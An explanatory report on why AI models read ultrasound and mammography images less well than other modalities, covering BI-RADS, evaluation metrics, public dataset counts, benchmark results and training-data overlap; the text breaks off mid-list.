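# Uneven AI performance across medical imaging modalities, and the shortage of ultrasound and mammography data

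## Imaging modalities, the AI models that read them, and how they are scored

An imaging modality is a technique for making medical pictures of the body, such as X-ray, computed tomography (CT), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), ultrasound or mammography. Hospitals already use artificial intelligence (AI) to help read images from several modalities, but its performance varies a lot between them and is often poor on ultrasound and mammography.

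Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CLIMB*, gathered 44 public clinical datasets and trained a single image network on all their images. They scored it by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network read chest X-rays fairly well, with an AUC of 0.817, and scored 0.774 on ultrasound, but its 0.558 on mammograms was little better than chance.

Several causes could produce numbers like these. The network may have been trained on too few mammograms, or cancer may be harder to find in a mammogram than fluid is in a chest image. The software may have shrunk the image until signs of disease were no longer visible, or the score may measure something other than how well the model reads images. Telling these causes apart requires some knowledge of what the images contain and what the scores measure.

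### What the images hold

A chest X-ray shows the whole depth of the chest in one flat grey image. Bone and fluid absorb more radiation than air does, so they look paler. The reader looks for pale patches in the lungs, fluid around them, an enlarged heart, and misplaced tubes or lines.

CT computes a stack of cross-sections from X-rays taken at many angles, so doctors use it to look for bleeding in the head or clots in the lungs. MRI uses a strong magnet and radio waves and distinguishes soft tissues better than CT. One MRI exam usually contains several sequences, each with its own contrast, so a brain tumour may stand out on one and be barely visible on another.

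Both techniques produce volumes, but many general AI models accept only 2D images. The review *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) notes that models such as Med-Flamingo use 2D slices instead. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (Florea, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on brain MRI using a single mosaic of three slices through the centre of each tumour. Searching the volume is a large part of a radiologist's work, and the model did not have to do it.

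Ultrasound differs from the other modalities because it is live video. The scanner sends high-frequency sound into the body through a probe and builds an image from the echoes many times a second, while the operator chooses the angle, pressure and settings. In the breast, the reader studies a lump's shape and edges and whether it casts a shadow, and moves the probe to check anything unclear. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* (Kumar and Blaivas, 2026) explains that the images are greyscale, grainy and low in contrast, and that what they show depends on the probe's position. Image quality varies with the device, the operator's skill and the patient's build, even within one scan. A model trained on images from one manufacturer's hospital machines frequently loses several points of AUC on images from handheld devices or another manufacturer's machines.

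Most public ultrasound collections contain still frames, so a model usually gets a single frame that someone else chose. *DrVD-Bench* (2025), which tests general models on five kinds of medical image, found that they performed worst on ultrasound and attributed this to the lack of video. This explanation is plausible, but a test that uses single images cannot show how much video would help.

A mammogram is an X-ray of a breast flattened between two plates. The standard screening exam has two views of each breast, one from above (craniocaudal, or CC) and one at an angle from the side (mediolateral oblique, or MLO). The images are often several thousand pixels on a side because signs of disease can be tiny. Calcifications, specks of calcium that may be well under a millimetre across, are sometimes the only visible sign of an early cancer. Many AI models first shrink the image to a few hundred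 pixels a side. *Mammo-FM* (2025), which describes a model built for breast images, reports an input size of 448 pixels a side for the image encoder of Google's MedGemma.

Reading a mammogram also depends largely on comparison. A shadow that appears in the view from above but not in the view from the side may just be overlapping tissue. A patch deserves a closer look if the other breast has no matching patch, and even more so if it was absent two years ago. *MammoClaw* (2026), an AI agent for mammograms, has one tool for comparing the two views of a breast and another for checking the opposite breast. A model that gets only one image and a question can't make either comparison. Florea and colleagues point out that expert radiologists often disagree even when they have all the views and the old exams.

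### BI-RADS and breast density

Radiologists record their conclusion about a breast image on a standard scale, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS).

| Category | Meaning | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete: the reader needs more images or the earlier ones | Not yet assessed |
| 1 | Nothing to report | Practically none |
| 2 | A finding, and a harmless one | Practically none |
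| 3 | Probably benign | Up to 2% |
| 4 | Suspicious | Between 2% and 95% |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more |
| 6 | Cancer that a biopsy has already proved | Known |

Two of these categories complicate the scoring of AI models. Category 0 means that more imaging is needed, though it looks like the lowest score. Category 4 covers nearly the full range of cancer likelihood, from unlikely to almost certain. Dai, Ke and colleagues (2025) note in *Performance of ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, and DeepSeek-R1* that benign and malignant findings overlap heavily within it. Radiologists therefore often split it into 4A, 4B and 4C.

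Unlike a biopsy result, which is a fact about the tissue, a BI-RADS category is a reader's opinion. A test that uses the category as the right answer measures agreement with a radiologist, and radiologists vary. The same applies to ultrasound, which has its own version of the scale. *Using a Large Language Model for Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System* (Su, Liang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that readers classify the same lumps differently.

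BI-RADS also grades breast density, separately from suspicion of cancer, so "BI-RADS B" refers to density and "BI-RADS 2" to suspicion. The density grade describes how much of the breast is glandular and fibrous tissue rather than fat, from A (almost all fat) to D (extremely dense). Dense tissue and tumours both appear white on a mammogram, so cancers are harder to see in dense breasts, but the grade doesn't show whether a particular breast contains one.

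### General and specialist models

A general model takes images from many modalities along with text, and produces a written answer. Examples include the big commercial chat models and models tuned on medical data, such as MedGemma and Lingshu. A specialist model handles one modality or one clinical task, and often returns only a number. One example is Koios DS Breast, which U.S. regulators have cleared to help doctors characterise breast lumps on ultrasound.

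On mammograms, specialist models do much better than general ones. *MammoSeek* (2026) tested both kinds on the same two sets of exams. General models given whole images, including medically tuned ones, stayed below an AUC of 0.63, while a cancer classifier from New York University (NYU) reached 0.80 on both sets. However, the classifier gives only a score, with no description or location, so a radiologist can't see what the score is based on. For ultrasound, Kumar and Blaivas argue that a general model shouldn't be assumed able to read the images until it has been trained and validated on ultrasound for that specific task.

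Developers usually train a general model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns broad patterns from a huge dataset, for instance by predicting the next word of a text or matching pictures to captions. Nobody has to label each picture with a diagnosis, but the model learns little about modalities that rarely appear in the dataset.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. It requires labelled examples, in which each question is paired with the right answer. Developers adjust the model's weights to make those answers more probable, which teaches the model to reproduce them.

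In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, often several to the same question. A program scores each one, and the update makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the medical model in *QoQ-Med* this way, starting from a pretrained image-and-text model and using 2.61 million question-and-answer pairs. The method depends on differences between answers, so if every attempt at a mammogram question is equally wrong, the update has no better answer to reinforce.

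### What the scores count

Suppose 5 of a clinic's 100 mammograms show cancer. A program that answers "normal" every time misses all 5, yet its plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 95%.

Sensitivity is the share of cancers a program flags, and specificity is the share of cancer-free images it clears. The AUC (area under the curve) uses graded scores and is the chance that a randomly chosen cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen cancer-free image, with ties counting half. For a program that only answers yes or no, the AUC equals the average of sensitivity and specificity.

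The F1 score for one label is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the correct uses of the label, FP the false alarms and FN the misses. Macro-F1 averages this over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The program that always answers "normal" has an F1 of 0.97 for "normal" and 0 for "cancer", so its macro-F1 is 0.49. A program that flags ten images and catches four of the five cancers has a macro-F1 of about 0.75.

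| Measure | Always "normal" | Flags 10, catches 4 of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 95% | 93% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 80% |
| Specificity | 100% | 94% |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.49 | 0.75 |

Ranked by plain accuracy, the useless program wins.

*Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared four open general models with a baseline that always gives the most common answer. None of the four beat the baseline on BI-RADS category, but Lingshu beat it on breast density, with 49.3% against 42.6%.

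The choice of measure can even reverse the ranking of the modalities. Besides their image network, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Med, a general medical model, on a question-and-answer version of the CLIMB data. Among the same three modalities, its plain accuracy was highest on mammography (74%), lower on ultrasound (58%) and lowest on chest X-rays (31%), the reverse of the image network's order. However, its sensitivity on mammograms was 30% and its specificity 70%. These add up to 100%, as they would if the answers were unrelated to the image. A program that labels a random 30% of images as cancer catches 30% of the cancers and clears 70% of the rest. Sensitivity and specificity on ultrasound and chest X-rays also add up to 100%, to within a fraction of a point. The 74% accuracy is probably little more than the frequency of the most common answers.

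Accuracy also depends on the proportion of cancers in the test set. *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 215 mammography cases, 131 of them malignant, with and without a mask marking a region of the image. With the mask, the model correctly identified 121 cancers, up from 88, but only 35 of the 84 benign cases, down from 52. Accuracy rose from 65% to 73%. At the same error rates, in a clinic where 5 in 100 cases are malignant, the mask would lower accuracy from 62% to 44%.

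AUC avoids that problem, but it doesn't measure how well a model performs at a particular alarm threshold. In the MammoSeek tests, the NYU classifier and a second specialist model, Mammo-CLIP, both ranked exams well, with AUCs of about 0.8. But with a threshold carried over from development data, they detected only 24% and 20%, respectively, of the suspicious breasts (BI-RADS 4 or 5) in one dataset.

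Macro-F1 can be much lower than accuracy for the same model. One of the models that Dai and colleagues trained for the QoQ-Med comparison has an accuracy of 0.696 on chest X-rays and a macro-F1 of 0.096. This can happen when accuracy also counts every disease that the model correctly leaves out. Scores on different measures are not comparable across modalities, and even a shared measure can mean different things if one modality's test has two possible answers and another's has fourteen.

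### Scarce data and hard tasks

Researchers often call ultrasound and mammography underrepresented or understudied. These terms can mean that few public images exist, that few papers study the modality, or that few benchmark questions cover it, and one can be true without the others. Papers also apply "understudied" to different modalities. CLIMB's selection criteria list brain-wave recordings, endoscopic video and graphs, one of its figures adds ultrasound and CT, and the QoQ-Med paper uses the term for ultrasound and mammography. Although CLIMB's figure includes CT, all five of the earlier medical models in the QoQ-Med comparison trained on CT, while only one trained on mammograms.

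Many breast ultrasound images exist, even though few are public. *Can Multimodal Decision Models Classify Breast Ultrasound Images?* (2026) cites BUSGen, a specialist model pretrained on more than 3.5 million breast ultrasound images.

A model may score poorly on a modality because training data is scarce or because the images are difficult to read, and the score alone can't show which. *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (2025) found weak results on rare types such as angiography and suggested that limited training data was the likely reason. In the same test, however, models scored higher on ultrasound than on CT or MRI, which is hard to explain by scarcity alone. D'Cunha, Lozano and colleagues (2026) compared models across 11 modalities in *MMBU* and caution that such differences alone do not show that training data is the cause.

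AI performance can vary widely between tasks within a single modality. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift* (2026) tested DINOv3, an image model with no mammography-specific pretraining. On mammograms from unfamiliar sources, it reached an AUC of 0.848 for breast density, 0.677 for cancer and 0.635 for BI-RADS category. The shortage of mammograms in its pretraining was the same for all three tasks, so it cannot explain why the model did so much better on density. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) reports a similar spread for four newer models, including GPT-6 Luna Decisions, which scored 0.92 to 0.99 on identifying the mammogram view and 0.66 to 0.71 on density.

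Even this comparison is imperfect, because every mammogram provides an example of breast density but very few show cancer. A model learning to detect cancer therefore has far fewer positive examples, and it must also find smaller features.

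## Counts of public data, papers and benchmark coverage by modality

The most explicit attempt to count public data and papers by modality is in the appendix of CLIMB. For each modality, Dai and colleagues added up the publicly available samples to measure data availability, and recorded the number of Google Scholar hits for queries such as "[modality] classification" to measure research attention.

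| Modality | Public samples | Google Scholar hits | What the sample figure contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 1,810,256 | 2.83 million | 99% from one challenge |
| X-ray | 595,264 | 1.08 million | 96% from two chest X-ray collections |
| Mammography | 24,697 | 56,100 | 81% from one Vietnamese collection |
| Pathology | 24,014 | 1.38 million | Two collections of tissue images |
| Fundus (photographs of the retina) | 18,067 | 848,000 | Three collections |
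| MRI | 14,807 | 931,000 | 3,517 images and 11,290 brain-network records |
| Ultrasound | 1,633 | 636,000 | Leaves out 10,247 heart videos |

From these figures Dai and colleagues concluded that mammography lacks research attention and ultrasound lacks data.

### What CLIMB's sample counts contain

The sample column does not count all public data. Its mammography figure is the sum of the three mammography collections in CLIMB: VinDr-Mammo with 20,000 images, CBIS-DDSM with 2,825 and the Chinese collection CMMD with 1,872. Dai and colleagues aimed for three to five collections per modality and excluded any that required ethics board approval or had a restrictive licence. A modality's total therefore depends mostly on the size of the few collections chosen for it.

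Nearly all of CLIMB's CT samples come from RSPECT, the data from a challenge on finding clots in the lungs. It contributes 1,790,594 samples, each a single slice. *Project Imaging-X* (Tang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 1,000 open datasets, lists the same challenge as 12,195 volumes. Without RSPECT, CT would have about as many samples as mammography: about 20,000 by CLIMB's total, or about 32,000 by its entries for the other four CT collections.

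The ultrasound count of 1,633 is too low because it omits EchoNet-Dynamic, a Stanford collection of 10,247 heart ultrasound videos that is part of CLIMB. It was perhaps left out because its labels trace the heart's main chamber instead of naming a disease. The other three ultrasound collections have at most 1,384 entries, so they don't add up to 1,633 either. With the heart videos, ultrasound would have nearly 12,000 samples, most of them whole videos.

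CLIMB has 3,517 MRI images, a seventh of its mammogram count. Adding its 11,290 records of brain networks, which are graphs computed from scans, brings the MRI total to 14,807. CLIMB also has fewer samples of fundus photography, pathology and endoscopy than of mammography.

The counts do not predict CLIMB's results either. The image network that scored 0.558 on mammograms reached an AUC of 0.873 on fundus photographs but only 0.671 on CT, which had a hundred times as many samples as fundus.

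### Counting papers

Google Scholar hits are a rough measure of research attention. A query like "endoscopic classification" also finds clinical articles on how doctors grade ulcers, while a search for "mammography" can miss papers that use "mammogram" or "breast screening". The exact counts therefore mean little, but CT has 50 times as many hits as mammography, which is probably too large a ratio for wording alone to explain.

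*On the public dissemination and open sourcing of ultrasound resources* (Alsharid, Guo and colleagues, 2025) counts papers by topic at MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image analysis.

| MICCAI year | Ultrasound papers | CT papers | MRI papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 32 | 95 | 128 |
| 2022 | 43 | 82 | 159 |
| 2023 | 51 | 126 | 185 |

The number of ultrasound papers grew by 59% in two years, faster than MRI (45%) or CT (33%), but there were still fewer than a third as many as on MRI. Ultrasound has about two thirds as many Scholar hits as MRI, but little more than a quarter as many MICCAI papers. CT has three times as many Scholar hits as MRI but fewer MICCAI papers. Ultrasound is behind both CT and MRI on each measure. Alsharid and colleagues give no figure for mammography.

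CLIMB also changes which modalities it calls "understudied" from page to page, and some of those labels seem at odds with its counts. It lists EEG (brain-wave recordings) and endoscopy as understudied, but EEG has 655,786 samples, more than X-ray, and endoscopy has 1.74 million Scholar hits, second only to CT. CT leads on both counts. The inconsistency matters because a main finding of CLIMB is that training on many tasks together helps understudied data most.

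### Larger surveys of datasets

Tang and colleagues covered a much wider range of datasets, released between 2000 and 2025. Among 2D images, they found about 1,657,000 X-rays, 1.4 million CT slices, 722,400 MRI slices and 457,663 ultrasound images, which is 280 times CLIMB's ultrasound total.

A single collection, RadImageNet, supplies 390,000 of the ultrasound images in the survey by Tang and colleagues, and its licence may restrict who can use them. Another 31,000 come from ImageCLEF 2016, a mixed collection that the survey counts in full three times, under ultrasound, MRI and positron emission tomography. The other 17 ultrasound datasets contain fewer than 37,000 images in total. RadImageNet also supplies most of the MRI total (673,000 images). Tang and colleagues warn that some datasets contain the same images under different names, which can invalidate a test if a developer trains on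 one dataset and tests on the other.

The mammography totals are even less reliable. The survey lists about 663,000 breast images in one group and 248,300 in another, together about twice the ultrasound total. In the first group, 640,000 come from the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge, whose contestants submitted programs for the organisers to run on the images and never received the images themselves. Without them, the first group shrinks to about 23,000, close to CLIMB's figure. Most of the second group comes from VICTRE, whose mammograms are computer simulations.

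The survey counts 56,609 3D ultrasound volumes in 27 datasets, compared with 523,847 MRI volumes in 231 datasets. It gives two totals for CT, 516,087 and 753,421 volumes, both at least nine times the ultrasound total. Video is the format that suits ultrasound best, but endoscopy makes up 85.9% of the 166,691 video samples, and ultrasound shares the remaining roughly 23,500 with every other modality.

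Surveys of a single modality find datasets that general surveys miss. Tang and colleagues' general survey lists about 800 breast ultrasound images in 2D datasets. Alsharid and colleagues, who surveyed only ultrasound, list six dedicated breast datasets of known size, with about 6,000 samples in total. Between April 2024 and September 2025, they found 72 public ultrasound datasets through search engines, social media, survey papers and ChatGPT.

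These ultrasound datasets have roughly 918,000 samples, though a sample may be an image, a video or a patient. About three quarters of the samples are in 13 datasets that researchers must request, and one heart ultrasound collection, MIMIC-IV-ECHO, accounts for 525,000. Anyone can download roughly 243,000 of the samples, but more than a fifth of those show phantoms, which are artificial stand-ins for a fetus or a heart. The search found only five fetal datasets and four prostate datasets, although doctors use ultrasound heavily in both areas.

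*Mammography datasets and artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection* (Mohideen, Prakash and Priyadharshini, 2026) compares ten major mammography collections. The eight unrestricted ones hold about 42,700 images, counting the images in CBIS-DDSM, a curated version of the older DDSM, only once. The two oldest, DDSM and the British MIAS, contain scans of film, which digital detectors have since replaced. The largest is VinDr-Mammo, with 20,000 digital images.

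In these surveys, ultrasound and mammography have less open data than chest X-ray and CT, but not always less than MRI. This is a narrower claim than the CLIMB table suggests. The size of the shortage can change tenfold or more depending on the unit counted, the access rules and whether one very large collection is included.

### Benchmarks that leave out mammography or ultrasound

Dai and colleagues compared CLIMB with four earlier clinical benchmarks. BenchMD includes mammograms but not ultrasound, while the other three, PMC-VQA, GMAI-MMBench and CARES, include ultrasound but not mammograms.

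The comparison marks each modality only as present or absent, so a modality marked present may have little data. BenchMD has 5.2 million samples, but 5.1 million of them are EEG recordings. The remaining 100,000 or so are split among mammography and five other types of data.

Newer evaluations can also lack a separate category for mammography. *Unifying Biomedical Vision-Language Expertise* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested a general image-and-text model on 58 datasets with 10.8 million images, sorted into nine modalities that include ultrasound but not mammography. A developer who relies on such a test can't see separately how well the model performs on mammograms.

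Dedicated mammography benchmarks partly fill the gap, but they draw on the same small pool of images. *MammoExpert* (2026), which tests step-by-step reasoning about mammograms, attributes its limited size to the shortage of public images, especially of rare cancer subtypes. It compensates by labeling each image in more detail, including descriptions of visible features and written reasoning.

### Why so few images become public

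Some of the steps between scanning an image and releasing it publicly are harder for ultrasound and mammography than for chest X-ray.

Many research teams have no need to release images from the hospital archives where they are first stored. Mohideen and colleagues report that most of the recent studies they reviewed used private or institutional data, which tend to have more varied patients, better labels and more clinical detail. Alsharid and colleagues note that most published work on fetal and prostate ultrasound also relies on private data. Other teams cannot reuse the images from these studies.

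A hospital must remove the patient's identity from an image before releasing it. CT and MRI files usually store the name in a header that software can blank. Ultrasound machines often write the name, date and measurements into the picture itself, so someone has to find and erase them in every frame. *Significant reduction in manual annotation costs in ultrasound medical image database construction* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 8,500 thyroid images from one hospital. The researchers checked that no patient names were visible and chose only images without arrows, measurement marks or the colour overlay that shows blood flow, which makes the set cleaner than what a doctor sees in practice.

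Each image also needs some text or a label for a model to learn from. For chest X-rays, written reports supply much of this. Tang and colleagues describe MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, which supply most of CLIMB's X-rays, as large datasets with paired reports. Software can extract labels from the reports, though with errors. Ultrasound has much less paired text. In their summary table, Alsharid and colleagues describe only one dataset by name as a collection of images with reports, a Chinese set of 7,390 samples covering the breast, thyroid and liver. Saved frames without a report don't show why the operator saved each one.

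Where no report exists, doctors must label the images by hand, which is expensive. Fu and colleagues had junior doctors label each thyroid nodule for suspicion of cancer, and senior doctors then checked and corrected the labels. The juniors agreed with the seniors on 76.9% of nodules, but less than half the time on the three most suspicious categories, which matter most and made up only 4.3% of nodules. The study suggests that a model trained on the first 1,360 images and altered copies of the rarer cases could reduce the juniors' work on the next batch by at least 30%.

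Mammograms are also hard to label because the best label often isn't in the image or its report. Proving that a suspicious patch is cancer takes a biopsy, and the result may arrive weeks later in a different record system. Becoming confident that a normal mammogram was truly normal can take years of follow-up. *A review of the machine learning datasets in mammography* found that some collections use biopsy results while others rely solely on doctors' opinions. VinDr-Mammo, the largest unrestricted collection in Mohideen and colleagues' list, provides BI-RADS categories and boxes around findings, but no biopsy results. The unrestricted collections in that list with pathology labels hold about 14,000 images, more than 10,000 of them film scans.

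CMMD's labels are based on biopsies, but Dai and colleagues found problems with the labels supplied and left the dataset out of CLIMB's experiments until experts could check them.

Users of EchoNet-Dynamic must register, and VinDr-Mammo requires a signed data agreement. Such rules slow researchers down, but they cannot explain why some modalities have more data than others, because the big chest X-ray collections have them too. MIMIC-CXR, for example, requires an approved account and training in research ethics. Chest X-ray differs because a few institutions made the effort to release hundreds of thousands of images.

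Ciobotaru, Corches and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-Task and Federated Learning for Breast and Lung Cancer Screening and Diagnosis* that most public breast and lung datasets hold only a few thousand images, and that a secure server big enough for a large image collection may be expensive.

Developers who can't get hospital images often take them from journals. Wang and colleagues trained a model on 2,911,190 image-and-text pairs from open-access articles in PubMed Central. More than half of those images have several panels, so one caption may cover an X-ray, a microscope slide and a graph. PubMedVision, another training set, draws on similar sources and uses an AI model to rewrite the text. *Bias-constrained multimodal intelligence for equitable and reliable clinical AI* (2026) uses 647,031 pairs from PubMedVision and describes the dataset's mix of modalities as severely skewed.

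Journal figures are a poor source of mammography data, although they can include any modality. Most screening exams are normal, but a published figure is more likely to show a single shrunken or cropped view of a striking abnormality. Training data drawn from these figures therefore contains few normal mammograms and rarely includes a full set of views.

### Images that exist but stay private

Far more breast images exist than researchers can download. New York University's screening dataset contains 1,001,093 images from 229,426 exams of 141,473 women, with labels based on biopsy results. *VinDr-Mammo*, the paper describing the Vietnamese collection, notes that the NYU dataset is not public. The NYU dataset is more than 20 times the size of all the unrestricted collections listed by Mohideen and colleagues. The gap is similar in ultrasound, where BUSGen was trained on 3.5 million images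 and the dedicated public breast collections contain about 6,000.

Many collections are neither fully open nor fully closed. Emory University's EMBED collection contains more than three million mammograms, and the university releases about a fifth of them to researchers who accept its terms. Researchers may disagree about whether that makes it public or restricted. *Toward explainable AI approaches for breast imaging* (2025) calls EMBED publicly available. It used 22,937 EMBED images and 29,470 from another public collection only to test a density model on outside data. The model was developed on 96,995 images from two screening sites in the University of Pennsylvania's health system, more than twice as many images as the eight unrestricted collections combined.

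The shortage of public mammograms limits some developers much more than others. A university hospital or a company with hospital partners can train a specialist model on hundreds of thousands of exams, while the developer of a general model may have only journal figures and a few small collections.

Federated learning is one way to train models on private images without releasing them. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own images and sends only the resulting weights to a central server. The server averages the weights, giving more influence to hospitals with more samples, and returns the new model for another round. Ciobotaru and colleagues report that most of the breast cancer studies they reviewed only simulated such a network. These studies can show that the method works, but they do not bring private archives into use.

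Some images would be missing even if every hospital opened its archive. Operators usually save only a few frames or short clips from an ultrasound exam, so most of what the probe showed is lost. Images of rare diseases would also remain scarce. Fu and colleagues note that medullary thyroid cancer often makes up less than 0.1% of a thyroid dataset, which would be fewer than 100 images in a collection of 100,000.

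## Benchmarks that compare models across several modalities

The amount of training data for a modality doesn't show how well models read it, so researchers ask the same models questions about several modalities and compare the scores. *DrVD-Bench*, one of the more detailed tests of this kind, has 7,789 image-question pairs on CT, X-ray, MRI, ultrasound and pathology (microscope images of tissue), but no separate category for mammography.

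Physicians wrote the questions for images from 24 public sources. Most are multiple choice and follow the order in which a doctor works: whether the image has a flaw, what kind of scan it is, which body part and organ it shows, what is abnormal, and what the diagnosis is. For some questions, the researchers digitally removed an organ or an abnormality and asked the model what was missing. The newest of the 19 models they tested was OpenAI's o3, from April 2025.

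The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of seven models on the visual questions. The last row is the average of the benchmark's random-guessing scores over the same tasks.

| Model | CT | X-ray | MRI | Ultrasound | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.1 | 69.9 | 65.7 | 59.4 | 81.6 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-34B (medical) | 65.5 | 61.4 | 64.1 | 61.0 | 78.0 |
| o3 | 68.9 | 69.9 | 61.2 | 52.6 | 76.2 |
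| GPT-4o | 64.8 | 63.1 | 62.5 | 57.4 | 75.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.9 | 67.9 | 58.4 | 50.0 | 79.6 |
| Grok-3 | 56.4 | 60.6 | 56.4 | 58.0 | 70.6 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B (medical) | 43.3 | 41.5 | 37.7 | 35.1 | 39.2 |
| Random guessing | 31.6 | 30.8 | 30.2 | 26.6 | 29.0 |

Ultrasound was the worst modality for 17 of the 19 models, and pathology was the best for 15. The pathology questions were easier partly because annotators had zoomed in on the relevant part of each slide. The researchers blame the poor ultrasound results on the use of single frames from what is normally a moving examination.

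Video may not have closed the gap for models of that generation, because extra frames help only if a model can find the relevant ones. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which introduces RadM-Bench, gave models a patient's history with either a few CT or MRI slices that a radiologist had selected or the whole scan as a video clip. All eight models that could process the clip at its full frame rate did worse with it than with the selected slices, by 5% to 31%. RadM-Bench left out cases that had only ultrasound images, so ultrasound may differ.

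### What lowers the ultrasound average

Each modality's score in DrVD-Bench is a plain average over its tasks, but the tasks differ between modalities. CT and X-ray have 11 tasks each, MRI has 12, ultrasound has eight and pathology has five. Ultrasound has no questions about image noise or viewing direction, which are among the easier tasks for CT, where GPT-4o scored 92% on both.

A fairer comparison uses only the eight tasks that CT, X-ray and ultrasound share. For GPT-4o, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, this shrinks the average gap between CT and ultrasound from 11.3 points to 5.2, and the gap between X-ray and ultrasound from 12.9 to 6.9. About half of the ultrasound gap for these four models therefore comes from the choice of tasks.

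The rest is concentrated in a few tasks. These are the average scores of the same four models, in percent:

| Task | CT | X-ray | Ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the body part | 87 | 95 | 55 |
| Name the organ | 66 | 72 | 40 |
| Name the abnormality | 36 | 48 | 52 |
| Choose the diagnosis | 59 | 28 | 53 |

The models had trouble identifying which part of the body an ultrasound frame showed. This matters less in a clinic, because the operator knows where the probe is and the file often records it. On diagnosis, the models did far worse on X-ray than on CT or ultrasound, scoring only a few points above guessing. Their ultrasound scores were close to their CT scores. These figures are rough, because ultrasound has only 63 diagnosis questions, which gives a score near 50% a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

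DrVD-Bench also asked the models to write reports on 475 images, and scores on this task hardly differed between modalities. It scored each report with BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how close a text is in meaning to a reference text. These scores also barely differed between models. OpenAI's o1 was 18 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro on the visual questions but only one point behind on the reports (89.4 against 90.4), so BERTScore could easily miss a large difference between modalities too.

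### Newer models

Developers have released several generations of models since then, but the larger tests of 2026 mostly report one average for all image questions. *Sage-Med* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, compares the lab's medical model with 77 others on public and private benchmarks covering more than 40 modalities. On the private benchmarks, which 14 hospitals and other institutions supplied, the lab's model averaged 57.7% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2-Sol averaged 51.2%. Those averages pool the modalities, so they can't show whether either model is weak on ultrasound. The paper also found that larger models were mainly better at text, and much less so at reading images.

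*MedBench v5* (2026) found a similar split between text and images. The leading models scored close together on its text questions, but on its image track even the strongest models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, averaged only about 50 points.

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 on 1,000 image questions from four benchmarks. Three of the four do not test ultrasound. According to the benchmark comparison in DrVD-Bench, VQA-RAD contains X-rays and CT, SLAKE contains both plus MRI, and PathVQA contains only pathology images.

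Two other tests list ultrasound and mammography separately. *Solve the Missing First Step* (2026) tested models on converting raw medical datasets into a standard form, so its rankings reflect skill at handling files as much as reading images. Gemini 3 Flash ranked first on ultrasound, CT, MRI and X-ray, Claude Opus 4.6 on pathology, and Composer 1.5, a model built for coding, on mammography. *A visual large language foundational model for medical image recognition* (2026) scored the written answers of six comparison models on three measures of agreement with a reference. The order of the modalities varied by model. One model scored almost the same on mammography (0.59, 0.57 and 0.54) as on ultrasound (0.58, 0.55 and 0.53).

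### Answer options and chance

When a test covers several modalities, its questions usually differ in more than the type of image. *Does Medical Specialization of VLMs Enhance Discriminative Power?* (Takeda and Sakai, 2026) trained a simple classifier on image features from each of 21 models, using one dataset for each of eight modalities. With features from MedSigLIP, the image encoder in MedGemma, accuracy was 82% on breast ultrasound, 77% on skin images, 66% on photographs of the retina and 64% on cervical cells. Ultrasound had the highest accuracy of these four, but it also had the fewest possible answers, with three, compared with nine for skin, five for the retina and 29 for cervical cells.

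A common correction subtracts the accuracy expected from guessing and rescales the result, so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

One of the networks in the study, ViT-L-16, was 73% accurate on both breast ultrasound and skin images. Random guessing would be right a third of the time on ultrasound and a ninth of the time on skin.

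| | Breast ultrasound | Skin images |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 3 | 9 |
| Accuracy | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chance | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Corrected score | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

After chance correction, the network looks better at skin images than at ultrasound. Macro-F1 reverses that order, probably because the skin dataset has several rare diseases that the network often misses. The correction removes the advantage of having few options, but not the effect of an uneven mix of cases.

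Chance accuracy also varies between tasks in the same modality. GPT-4o scored 50% on spotting flaws in ultrasound images, which is no better than random guessing (53%). The same score would be well above chance on a question with four options.

### Image sources and training overlap

Some public images contain marks unrelated to disease. Takeda and Sakai found that models grouped the 780 images in their breast ultrasound dataset partly by the words written on them, such as "BREAST" and "AXILLA" (the armpit), and by lines drawn across the tumours. When they mapped which parts of an image drove a classifier's decision, the words stood out. DrVD-Bench uses images from the same dataset, so its ultrasound scores may partly depend on how models respond to such marks.

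A benchmark score is also inflated if a model has seen the test images, or closely related ones, in training. In *MEDSIGHT*, Chang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to name and outline abnormalities in eight modalities, and scored each diagnosis by how much of the expected answer appeared in the reply. Their model had the best diagnosis score in seven modalities, but on ultrasound it scored 51.7 and an earlier medical model, MedPLIB, scored 71.9. They attributed the ultrasound result to this kind of inflation.

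Chang and colleagues point out that most of their ultrasound cases are breast tumours, and that MedPLIB's training data overlaps strongly with them. This may be part of the explanation, but there are three problems with it:

- Their own model's training data also partly overlaps with the source datasets of the test, as they acknowledge.
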